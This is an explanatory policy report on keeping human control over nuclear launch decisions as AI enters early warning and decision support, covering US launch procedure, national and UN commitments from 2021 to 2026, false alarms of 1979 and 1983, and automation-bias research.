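# Human control of nuclear launch decisions in the age of AI

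## How a decision to launch nuclear weapons is made, and where machines come in

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of people, sensors, procedures and links that a state uses to detect an attack, decide on a response and send orders to its nuclear forces. Machines have been part of it almost from the start. In the late 1950s, the American air-defence system SAGE linked its command centres through one of the first computer networks (Cortino and Murphy, 2026, *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*). Armed forces are now adopting artificial intelligence, and the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists seven nuclear-armed states whose governments have endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. How much such an endorsement covers depends on the steps between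 a first warning and a launch, and on who or what carries out each step.

The United States is the best example because so much of its procedure is public. Some estimates put its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) at 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). These systems developed piecemeal over decades. Together they have to meet what Cortino and Murphy call the "always/never" requirement. The forces must always be able to carry out a launch that the president orders, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without the president's authority. The two goals are in tension because speed helps ensure that an ordered launch happens, but the checks that help prevent accidental or unauthorized use take time.

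### From the first signal to the firing crews

Infrared satellites detect the heat from a ballistic missile's engines almost at once. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) uses official documents and interviews with former officials to reconstruct what happens next. The satellites send their data to ground stations, which process it and pass the results to the US-Canadian warning command NORAD in Colorado, Strategic Command (STRATCOM, which runs the nuclear forces) in Nebraska, and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. The process is largely automatic up to this point.

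People enter the process at the assessment stage, when analysts estimate the size of the apparent attack and ask whether it makes sense given the international situation, as Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) describe in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress ordered. The analysts also need confirmation from two independent sources that work on different physical principles, normally infrared satellites and ground radar, because the two are unlikely to have the same fault at the same time. The radars, in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain, can detect an intercontinental missile about ten minutes after launch. The two-source rule does not bind the president, who, as Knight-Boyle points out, could order a launch before the radar data arrive.

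Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, finds that American doctrine has warning crews accept some possible false warnings of regional attacks in exchange for earlier alerts.

If the warning still seems credible, officers convene a conference call. It normally starts among advisers and moves up to the president, though in a massive surprise attack the duty officer at the Pentagon or the head of STRATCOM would probably bring in the president immediately. The STRATCOM commander briefs the president on the options, and the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff can advise if they are on the line. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, reports that in exercises and real alerts over the previous decade, the call often failed to reach key advisers in time and sometimes included only the president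 and the STRATCOM commander. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order.

The president usually chooses from a book of prepared strike plans in the "football", the briefcase that a military aide carries near the president at all times. Planners have matched weapons to targets years in advance, and lawyers have reviewed the results. One former aide compared the simplified list to a Denny's breakfast menu. The president can also ask STRATCOM for a new plan. That works for a handful of weapons, but in a crisis there would be no time to design a strike with hundreds. The president can also do nothing and wait for the attack to land.

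To give an order, the president reads out a code from a card known as the "biscuit". The code proves the president's identity but does not unlock any weapon. The Pentagon command centre then converts the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which contains the chosen plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the missiles.

Launch crews compare the message with codes in their own safes. Firing from a submarine takes four people. Five crews of two officers share responsibility for a squadron of fifty land-based missiles. Each crew enters the number of the plan into its launch computer, and its two officers turn their keys together at the set time. Two crews are enough to launch the missiles, even if the other three refuse. Nobody can recall or disarm the missiles after launch.

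### The minutes left for the president

A missile from Russia needs about 30 minutes to reach the United States. A simple budget, for a president who wants radar confirmation first and wants to fire the land-based missiles before the attack arrives, looks like this:

| Step | Minutes | Minutes left | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight of the incoming missile | 30 | 30 | Congressional Research Service |
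| Satellite detection and radar confirmation | about 10 | 20 | Knight-Boyle |
| Sending the order and firing the silo missiles | up to 5 | 15 | Blair |

The president has less than fifteen minutes to decide, because that time must also cover the analysts' assessment, getting people on the line, moving the president to a secure place and the briefing, which Blair says may shrink to 30 seconds. Estimates of the time left for the decision differ. Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, adopt a figure of at most twelve minutes from a commission of the disarmament group Global Zero. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who say less than ten. Blair gives six or less for some high-threat situations, and Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, arrives at two or three at best. Nobody has run the procedure under a real attack, and much of the spread presumably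 comes from how long each author allows for assessment and for assembling the conference.

Missiles from a submarine near the American coast might arrive in 15 minutes. Sending the order and firing would take the same five minutes, leaving ten for everything else, from the first satellite signal to the president's decision. Radar would detect a closer launch sooner, but time would still be short. Cortino and Murphy expect hypersonic glide vehicles, which manoeuvre in flight, to cut decision time further, and warning teams would probably be unable to predict the vehicles' targets.

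### Launching on warning, or waiting

The deadline arises from missile flight time and the United States' decision to keep the option of launch on warning, which means firing after its sensors detect an attack but before the attack lands. American officials usually call this "launch under attack". Missile silos cannot move, so a president who wants to use the missiles inside them must launch before the incoming warheads arrive. The same attack might also destroy the command network needed to order any reply.

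A second strike, meaning retaliation by forces that have survived the attack, allows more time to decide. Submarines on patrol are very hard to find and can wait months for orders, Blair writes. They take some 12 to 15 minutes to fire after receiving the order, but this delay matters little if they don't have to fire before incoming warheads land. A president who relied on them could wait for explosions to confirm that an attack was real, then spend days working out who had launched it and how to respond. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* lists the extra time and the lower risk of answering a false alarm as advantages of waiting, but notes the drawback that any nuclear detonation on American soil would be a catastrophe.

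A second strike requires surviving submarines, a surviving person with the authority to order it, and a working communication link between them. Chambers and colleagues see the possible loss of that link as a source of time pressure in a large attack. Blair, who wants to abolish launch on warning, sees the same weakness, and the first priority in his alternative is to evacuate the president quickly to a survivable command centre.

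Sources disagree about how much the deadline presses a president in practice. The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) says that the United States can launch under attack but does not rely on doing so, and that its forces can withstand a first strike. Chambers and colleagues likewise stress that presidents may take as long as they like, and that exercises now focus less on a massive surprise attack. Blair, by contrast, describes officers "jamming" the president, or pressing for a quick decision. He cites General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, who said that the procedure in practice pushed presidents "invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". These accounts conflict less than they seem to. No rule obliges the president to launch, but as long as the option exists, somebody has to present it to the president before the deadline, and the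 whole procedure leads up to that decision.

Defenders of the option say it deters an attacker who hopes to destroy the American missiles on the ground, because the president might fire them within minutes. For that reason, Chambers and colleagues advise against giving up the option. Brown and Lewis would leave some forces on alert but have the president order the military to plan and exercise for retaliation over days. That would change what everyone in the conference expects to happen, and those expectations may matter more than the hardware.

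Other states organize launch decisions differently. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, reports that in every known case a national leader or group of leaders makes the decision and a human chain of command passes it on. Russia officially places oversight with its "highest military and political leadership", which suggests more than one person. China long lacked the option of prompt launch, but Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security sees evidence that it is now building the satellites and radars that would give its leaders that option and subject them to the same deadline.

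### What a human in the loop controls

Discussions of military AI distinguish three degrees of human involvement. With a human *in* the loop, the system cannot act until a person authorises the action. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human *out of* the loop, the system acts without human authorisation or supervision. The Arms Control Association traces the usual definition of "in the loop" to a 2012 Pentagon policy on weapons that select and engage targets.

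A nuclear launch involves many steps, and the degree of human control can vary from one to the next. American satellites detect missiles automatically, but no missile leaves its silo until the president and several officers have acted. Saying that a human is in the loop therefore means little unless one specifies the step. "Human control" can refer to at least three separate powers.

One is authorising the launch. In the United States this power is firmly in human hands, at the top and again at the keys.

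Another is judging the information behind the launch, and a person can have the power to authorise a launch with almost no ability to judge that information. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes a hypothetical automated chain that begins with raw sensor data and ends with a high-confidence recommendation to the national leader. A human would still be in the loop but would have only the machine's output to go on, and people already tend to defer to computers. Missile crews are already in something like this position. They can check that an order is authentic, but Knight-Boyle notes that they have effectively no context for it, and so no basis for deciding whether it is lawful or wise.

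Control can also mean being able to stop a launch, and the present system is weak in this respect even without AI. Before the order goes out, senior officers can ask questions, and they must refuse an illegal command. This safeguard works best when the president raises the subject unprompted and there is time to talk, but there is very little time when warheads are incoming. After the launch order is sent, STRATCOM could send a termination order, but Blair thinks it would almost certainly arrive too late.

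### Where AI could enter

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* points out that machine learning is another way of programming a computer, so AI could in principle be used wherever nuclear forces already use computers. It adds that the public does not know how any particular state uses AI in nuclear command and control. However, the steps of a launch show where it could be used.

The nearest use of AI is in analysing sensor data. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes American early warning as semi-automated, with human operators interpreting the data. In 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. The next use is in summarising information for the leader. Chambers and colleagues reported in 2019 that the Air Force was leading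 work on a decision-support tool, since a president with very little time to decide would otherwise depend on voice or video conferencing. Such a tool need not contain AI, but it is an obvious place to use it. Both uses affect the power to judge but not the power to authorise a launch.

Planning options is slow, skilled work that STRATCOM has been trying to speed up for decades. Software that matched weapons to targets could let a president ask for a new plan in a crisis, when today there is only time to choose from a prepared menu. Whoever or whatever drafts the options also influences the president's choice. Transmitting an order mostly involves formatting, encryption and code matching, which ordinary software can do. Automating transmission completely would save a minute or two, but it would remove the officers who are best placed to question an order. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear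 Weapons* finds no serious proposal to let a computer decide whether to launch, although some states have built systems to ensure retaliation after their leaders are dead.

Torges (2026) argues in *Single points of failure in military AI command* that when a machine replaces a person in any military chain of command, there is one fewer person who might question or refuse a bad order. Once one side automates, its rivals may feel forced to do the same. The worry is that detection and action would then run at computer speed, too fast for people to deliberate at each step, and that a leader would still make the final decision but have no time to doubt what the machines had reported.

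## What governments have promised about human control

The idea of a public promise came from the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which in 2021 recommended that key states declare that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". According to the Arms Control Association, the commission also wanted the United States to hold separate talks with Russia and China on how AI might affect stability in a crisis. The proposed promise covered only authorisation, not the earlier steps. The commission expected AI to "help automate some of the intermediate stages of the decision process" in finding and striking targets. Daryl Kimball quotes this forecast in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026).

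China, France, Russia, Britain, the United States, India and Pakistan have since endorsed human control in some form. Israel and North Korea are not on the association's list.

### The statements of 2022 to 2024

Britain's defence AI strategy of June 2022 promised "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". The promise does not rule out AI in those systems, and "political" presumably means that ministers make the final decision.

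A month later, France, the United Kingdom and the United States went further in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper for a conference reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty recognises these three countries, Russia and China as nuclear-weapon states. In paragraph 5, the three governments promised that people would control and take part in "all actions critical to informing and executing" a government's decisions about using nuclear weapons. This wording extends the promise back towards the first warning and forward to the firing crews. The paper never mentions artificial intelligence, so the promise applies to older kinds of software too.

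In the same paragraph, the three governments also promised to continue ensuring "a deliberate process allowing leaders sufficient time to gather information" and weigh their options in a crisis. They did not specify how many minutes. Launch on warning leaves an American president less than fifteen minutes to decide, so whether the United States keeps this promise depends on what counts as sufficient. The US government could argue that no president has to launch before the warheads land. The later statements in the Arms Control Association's collection repeat the clause on human control but omit the one on time, even though time is easier to measure than control.

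In October 2022 the Biden administration adapted the promise in its Nuclear Posture Review, an official statement of nuclear policy. It promised to keep a human "in the loop", a stricter term than "involvement" because the system must wait for a person's authorisation. The promise covered decisions to end the use of nuclear weapons as well as to begin it.

Many more countries adopted the wording of the 2022 working paper in September 2024. At a summit in Seoul on responsible military AI, about 60 of the 100 countries present endorsed a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" that repeated it, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024). They included Pakistan and the three Western nuclear powers. China did not endorse it, and Russia was not invited because of its invasion of Ukraine. The White House had already disclosed that China refused to commit to leaving nuclear decisions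 to humans. Chinese diplomats had told the UN that powerful weapons should stay under human control, but Beijing had avoided saying so directly about nuclear launch.

Two months later, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" at their last meeting before Biden left office. MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported that China had never made this statement before. The meeting was otherwise tense, and Xi used much of his opening remarks to attack American controls on technology exports. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that neither country had been about to hand its weapons over to AI. Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* quotes him calling human control over the decision "a good place to start". The statement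 was much narrower than the one China had declined to endorse in Seoul, which may be why Xi could accept it.

The United States also wrote the principle into its own rules. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) describes a framework for AI in national security that the White House issued in October 2024. The framework bans agencies from using AI to remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions, and no agency can obtain a waiver. Yet it also lets agencies issue intelligence reports based "solely" on AI output, as long as they warn the reader. If a properly labelled report of this kind reached the officers who advise the president in a crisis, whether it breached the ban would depend on whether writing it was a "critical" action, and the word has no agreed meaning.

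Congress chose weaker language in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025, which declared a policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions in execution" of the president's decisions on nuclear use. That clause protects the role of the officers who pass on the order and turn the keys, but does not mention the information the president receives.

### The statements of 2025 and 2026

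China's November 2025 white paper on arms control returned to general language. It called for humans to take "the ultimate responsibility" and for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control, without singling out nuclear launch. In February 2026, India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control".

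Three of the five recognised nuclear powers addressed human control in their national reports to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 2026 review conference. France referred to the 2022 promise. Russia stated that people's involvement and judgment have a "decisive role" in nuclear matters. The Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. This is close to the Biden version but omits the phrase "all actions critical to". "In all cases" could make the promise stricter by ruling out exceptions, but one human somewhere in the process might now be enough, whereas the older text seemed to require one at every critical action. The Arms Control Association treats the US report as a reaffirmation of existing policy, and the drafters may well have intended no change. The conference ended without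 an agreed outcome document, and Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, records it as a failure.

That September, Donald Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents and on faster work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They met again in Shenzhen in November and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes him more fully as saying that "Humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". "SI" stands for superintelligence, the administration's preferred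 term for advanced AI. Taken literally, this means that the AI makes the decision and a human only takes part. Bessent added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", which would surely include a nuclear strike. However, a television interview is a poor basis for close reading, and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

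### What the different wordings permit

| Statement | Key words | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| US commission, 2021 | "only human beings can authorize" | Authorisation |
| French, British and US paper, 2022; Seoul blueprint, 2024 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" | Information and execution, where "critical" |
| Biden–Xi, November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
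| Section 1638, for 2025 | "positive human actions in execution" | Carrying out the order |
| China, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems" | Weapons in general |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Decisions |
| Russia, 2026 | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" | The whole nuclear field, with no step named |
| United States, 2026 | "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Information and execution |

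A hypothetical system shows why the wording of these phrases matters. Software combines satellite and radar data, concludes that an attack is real, ranks the possible responses and recommends one. The president approves it. A second program then encrypts the order, sends it and launches the missiles without involving any officers.

This arrangement would be compatible with the Biden–Xi statement, because a human made the decision to use the weapons. It would conflict with section 1638, because nobody took positive action to execute the order. The 2022 working paper would also require people to control the assessment of the attack and the drafting of the options if those steps are "critical", which they very likely are.

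The broader wording also has a gap. Satellites detect missiles automatically, and every later step depends on that detection. If detection is critical, human control of it must mean that analysts check the result later. But then a government could automate one step after another, leave a single analyst to confirm the final output, and still say that a human controlled the information. The 2022 paper sets no minimum for how much that analyst must know or be able to question. The term "in the loop", which comes from weapons policy, doesn't help much either, because it is much less clear what it means to authorise an assessment than to authorise a strike.

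The phrase "the decision to use" also doesn't specify when the decision is made. A leader who switched on an automatic retaliation system in peacetime could claim to have made the decision then.

The part of the promise about information already matters in practice. In March 2026 the head of Strategic Command said that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission", where they help analyse and interpret large streams of data. Kimball quotes the remark as a warning. The narrow Biden–Xi wording doesn't cover these uses. The remark doesn't show that the promise has been broken, because people may still check what the software produces.

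### Russia's objection to undefined terms

In comments to the UN on military AI in December 2024, Russia described human control as "an important constraint" and held the human decision-maker responsible for any use of force. But it opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" and "context-appropriate human control and judgement" into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them. It raised the same objection to "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability", qualities that other states want military AI to have.

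Russia has a point, because a state cannot tell whether it complies with a duty of "meaningful" control until the term is defined, and its rivals could interpret the word to support any accusation. The Arms Control Association, which wants stronger commitments, also finds no agreed definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) quotes Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, telling reporters that "it's quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control".

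Still, Russia's own 2026 report relies on a "decisive role" for human judgment, a phrase no better defined than those the report rejects. Vagueness is a reason to negotiate a definition, but Russia voted against the UN General Assembly's 2025 proposal to work on common understandings.

### The UN vote

Mexico led the drafting of the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command and control, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, adopted on 1 December 2025. In it, member states demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole. They urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies ruling out any system that could "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to report voluntarily on how they carry out those policies. The preamble quotes both the Biden–Xi wording and the broader 2022 wording.

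The United Nations vote on the text was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for it, although most of them say they already do what it called for. France, Britain, the United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

*Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, lists their reasons. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves before the Assembly did. France, Britain and the United States objected that the text left out the potential benefits of AI for nuclear command and control, and China made a similar argument. Pakistan wanted the text to cover risks beyond command systems and to recognise that states differ in how they run those systems and how much they disclose.

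The Western governments that cited benefits in their explanation want at least the option of using AI in these systems. The Assembly's demand covers the whole system, while the 2022 promise covers only "critical" actions, so their no votes are consistent with their narrow reading of that promise. The resolution is not binding, and changes during drafting had already weakened it considerably, as Egypt's delegate complained in the United Nations transcript of the debate.

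States without nuclear weapons have continued to press for human control. At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that have committed to a treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to ensure it. Lederer (2026) reported in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* that all nine of those states stayed away.

### What the promises are worth

Perry World House writes that governments have found launch by an algorithm "relatively easy to disavow" but have made no formal commitment to renounce it. Sullivan conceded that neither side had been planning to hand launch decisions to an algorithm. A promise not to do what nobody intends to do is easy to make, so it is weak evidence of restraint.

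The commitment may still be useful later, because a future government that wanted an automatic launch system would have to go back on a public statement, and its own officials could cite that statement against it. The norm shows some signs of spreading and lasting. China went from refusing the commitment to affirming it within months, Pakistan now urges every nuclear power to endorse the principle, and the Trump administration kept a policy it had inherited from Biden. However, six nuclear-armed states voted against the Assembly's version, so governments have become more willing to make the promise, but on their own terms.

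A promise of human control is hard to verify. Satellites can count missile silos, but they cannot show whether an analyst or a program wrote an assessment, and a software update could quickly change which one does. Inspectors would need access to the systems that states guard most closely, and what they learned might help an enemy disable those systems. In their 2022 working paper, the three Western powers praised arms control that is "reciprocal and verifiable", but they proposed no way to verify human control.

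### Making the promises checkable

Agreed definitions would be the obvious start, because without them nobody can identify a breach. Negotiators could avoid some of Russia's objections by dropping adjectives like "meaningful" and listing the steps at which a person must act, such as confirming an attack or turning a key. But the list might reveal how a state's procedures work, and governments could treat any step left off it as open to automation. Many governments would also rather stay flexible while the technology is new, and might argue that AI changes too fast for any text to keep up. Perry World House thinks this last worry is overstated, because armed forces adopt new technology slowly and an agreement would therefore govern systems that develop over years rather than months. Negotiators could also borrow testing standards from commercial AI without exposing secret programmes, because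 those standards are already partly public.

The reporting that the General Assembly asked for would require less. Each state would publish its policy, and others could compare its later conduct or wording with that policy. A state could still publish one policy and follow another.

In a fail-safe review, an independent team with access to secret information checks whether a state's safeguards would prevent accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025) finds that only the United States is known to have carried out comprehensive reviews. It has completed two, both ordered by Congress. The first, from 1990 to 1992, appears to have led the US Navy to add coded locks to its submarine-launched Trident missiles. The second finished shortly before Trump took office in 2025. As of October that year, his administration had not commented publicly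 on it, and Berghofer assumed that Congress had not yet been briefed.

In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, Isabelle Williams argues for new reviews that address AI. She argues that keeping a human in the loop is not enough if leaders depend on AI-generated assessments, and that governments first need to find out where their nuclear systems already use AI. A government could do this through a review without giving a rival access to its systems. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, but Williams doubts that either assumption holds for AI. Expertise is also a problem because most people who build advanced models do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand the models.

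Williams's organisation and Berghofer's, the European Leadership Network, have promoted these reviews together since 2020, but Berghofer acknowledges obstacles. Russia and China might not reciprocate. Some countries without nuclear weapons may suspect that talk of safety is a substitute for disarmament. French officials reject the term "fail-safe" and prefer their own system of government control. French law sets out that system, and Parliament receives reports on it. Britain has no single public document that sets out its own system.

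A secret review can make a country's own weapons safer, but it doesn't prove to a rival that humans are in control. Publishing enough detail to prove it could expose the weaknesses the reviewers found. The American reviews also depended on a legislature that could order them and demand the results, and Russia and China have no obvious equivalent.

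## Whether leaders can still judge an attack when AI helps to warn and advise

A government that promises human control over the information behind a nuclear decision assumes that someone can tell a false warning from a true one. American and Soviet officers did this at least twice during the Cold War, in different ways.

### Two false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other American command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Missile crews went on alert, fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president aboard. Somebody had mistakenly loaded a training tape of a simulated attack into a working warning computer. Officers checked the raw data from the satellites and radars, found no missiles, and called off the alert within minutes.

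On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet satellite-warning centre near Moscow when its computer reported one American missile launch, then four more. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and relations with Washington were very poor. Petrov still reported the warning as a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. In later interviews he described the decision as a fifty-fifty guess. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warning.

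Herbert Lin of Stanford University argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that an AI system combining all the warning data in 1979 would almost certainly have taken the tape for a real attack, because a realistic tape supplies every reading that a real attack would. In his view, only someone who could look beyond the sensor data would have caught the error. That seems too strong for 1979, because the sensors were working properly and software with its own connection to them might have detected sooner than the officers did that their readings didn't match the tape. Lin's point fits 1983 better, because the sensor was wrong and Petrov had to rely on what he knew about how a nuclear war would start. Engineers could have designed software to recognise sunlit clouds, but only once they knew that such clouds could cause a false alarm.

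### How much an alarm proves

Whether to believe an alarm depends on how often the system makes mistakes and on how likely an attack was to begin with. Suppose that the chance of an attack is 0.1% a year, that the system detects 99% of attacks, and that it gives one false alarm every ten years. Over 100,000 such years there would be 100 attacks, of which the system would detect 99, and 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of the 10,099 alarms would be real, or about 1%. In general:

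share of alarms that are real = (yearly chance of attack × detection rate) ÷ (yearly chance of attack × detection rate + false alarms per year)

| Yearly chance of attack | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | one in 10 years | about 1% |
| 0.1% | one in 100 years | about 9% |
| 1% | one in 100 years | about 50% |

These inputs are only illustrative, since nobody knows the real chance of an attack, but the formula shows which improvements matter. Raising detection from 99% to 100% leaves the first result at about 1%. Cutting false alarms by 90% raises it to about 9%, though ten out of eleven alarms would still be false. While a 1% chance of an attack is a very poor reason to launch, an alarm in the first row is still a good reason to wake the president, because the chance on an ordinary day would be about one in 365,000.

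The last row could describe a year of high international tension. The warning equipment is the same as in the row above, but an alarm is much more likely to be real because an attack was more likely beforehand. Leaders judge that likelihood from intelligence reports and advisers, so AI used there can affect how they interpret an alarm even if the warning sensors don't use AI.

### What AI could improve, and what it could break

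The main argument for using AI in early warning is that it could reduce false alarms. Agahi describes machine-learning software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Other software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with recordings of known missiles, or look for odd readings that suggest a broken sensor. Detecting broken sensors may be the most useful of these, because technical failures caused several past false alarms. Analysts may also struggle to get through the growing volume of satellite and radar data in a crisis. Processing it faster would leave the president more of the few minutes available for a decision.

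The software would have almost no data from which to learn what a nuclear missile attack looks like. Missile tests and space launches provide plenty of recordings of rockets, but no country has ever been attacked with nuclear missiles. Developers would have to simulate an attack, and their simulations would reflect their own assumptions about how an enemy would act. Agahi distinguishes detecting a launch, which AI may do well, from deciding whether the launch is a genuine threat, which takes political and military context that the software may lack.

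Its mistakes would also be hard to diagnose. Lin explains that an advanced machine-learning system stores what it has learned in a vast set of numbers that people generally cannot translate into rules. It can report that a pattern resembles an attack without giving a reason that an officer could check. James Johnson, author of *AI and the Bomb* (2023), is among the more worried scholars. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) summarises Johnson as warning that opaque machine reasoning and shorter decision times could undermine the careful signalling on which nuclear stability depends.

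Combining sensors can also weaken the rule that radar must confirm a satellite warning, because the rule relies on the two failing independently. Suppose, in the first row of the table, that radar confirms 99% of real attacks and 1% of false satellite alarms. An alarm confirmed by both is then about 50% likely to be real, up from 1%. Now suppose that one false alarm in ten comes from a fault in the software that combines the two, so that both appear to show an attack. The chance that a confirmed alarm is real falls to about 8%, but the officers would still see two confirmations. Keeping a separate route to the raw data, like the one the officers used in 1979, would protect against this, but it would take some of the time and people that automation is supposed to save.

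Lin accepts some nuclear uses of AI and thinks it could help to resolve conflicting signals. He suggests that applications are safer when mistakes do little harm, people have time to review the output, they can check it against a known correct answer, and the rest of the system can work without the AI. Predicting when a missile part will wear out does well on these criteria. Judging whether an attack has begun does badly on most of them, although a tool that only flags faulty sensors would do better.

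Paul Scharre and Michael Depp also saw both opportunities and risks in 2024 when they wrote about AI in the nuclear chain of command. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) found that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work continued, such as protecting nuclear command networks from cyberattack, but the department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. This is compatible with the Strategic Command chief's remark that AI is now "integral" to the command's mission, since the command analyses a lot of data not directly connected with a launch. Beyond such general statements, the public record consists mostly of contracts and development plans.

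### Whether people check the machine

Officers can make up for faulty software only if they are willing to contradict it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves trust. Armed forces have made both mistakes. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the Patriot air-defence system's automated tracking and identification, together with a habit of relying on its automatic settings, contributed to three deaths. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

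Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and how well tested they said its source was.

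People changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with a moderate amount and 16% among those with the most. The researchers interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. But these figures combine good and bad advice, and changing an answer is an error only if the advice is wrong. Participants had also got barely half of the practice rounds right, about the same as guessing, so they had reason to listen to a supposed expert.

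A later experiment by Kahn and colleagues examined responses to correct and incorrect advice separately. In 2025, they gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%, including trials where the advice was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that the rates when the advice was wrong were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. Both groups turned down correct advice much more often, in about 45% of all trials, though some participants may have just trusted their first answer.

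The results are encouraging about training, but with reservations. The cadets had also done much better in the practice rounds, getting 77% right against the public's 52%. A difference remained after adjusting for this, but there was no way to tell whether West Point's teaching caused it. The cadets were about 22 years old and identifying pictures of aircraft, with no lives at stake. The experiment also could not test what people do when a machine fails to raise an alarm.

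Cadets switched almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested rather than still in testing. That is sensible if the description is accurate, but a nuclear warning system can only be tested on ordinary launches and simulated attacks. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A warning system that gave one false alarm a century would be better than one that gave ten, but most of its operators would never see it fail. They might find its first alarm very convincing, even though, by the figures in the second row of the table, there would still be a ten in eleven chance that it was false.

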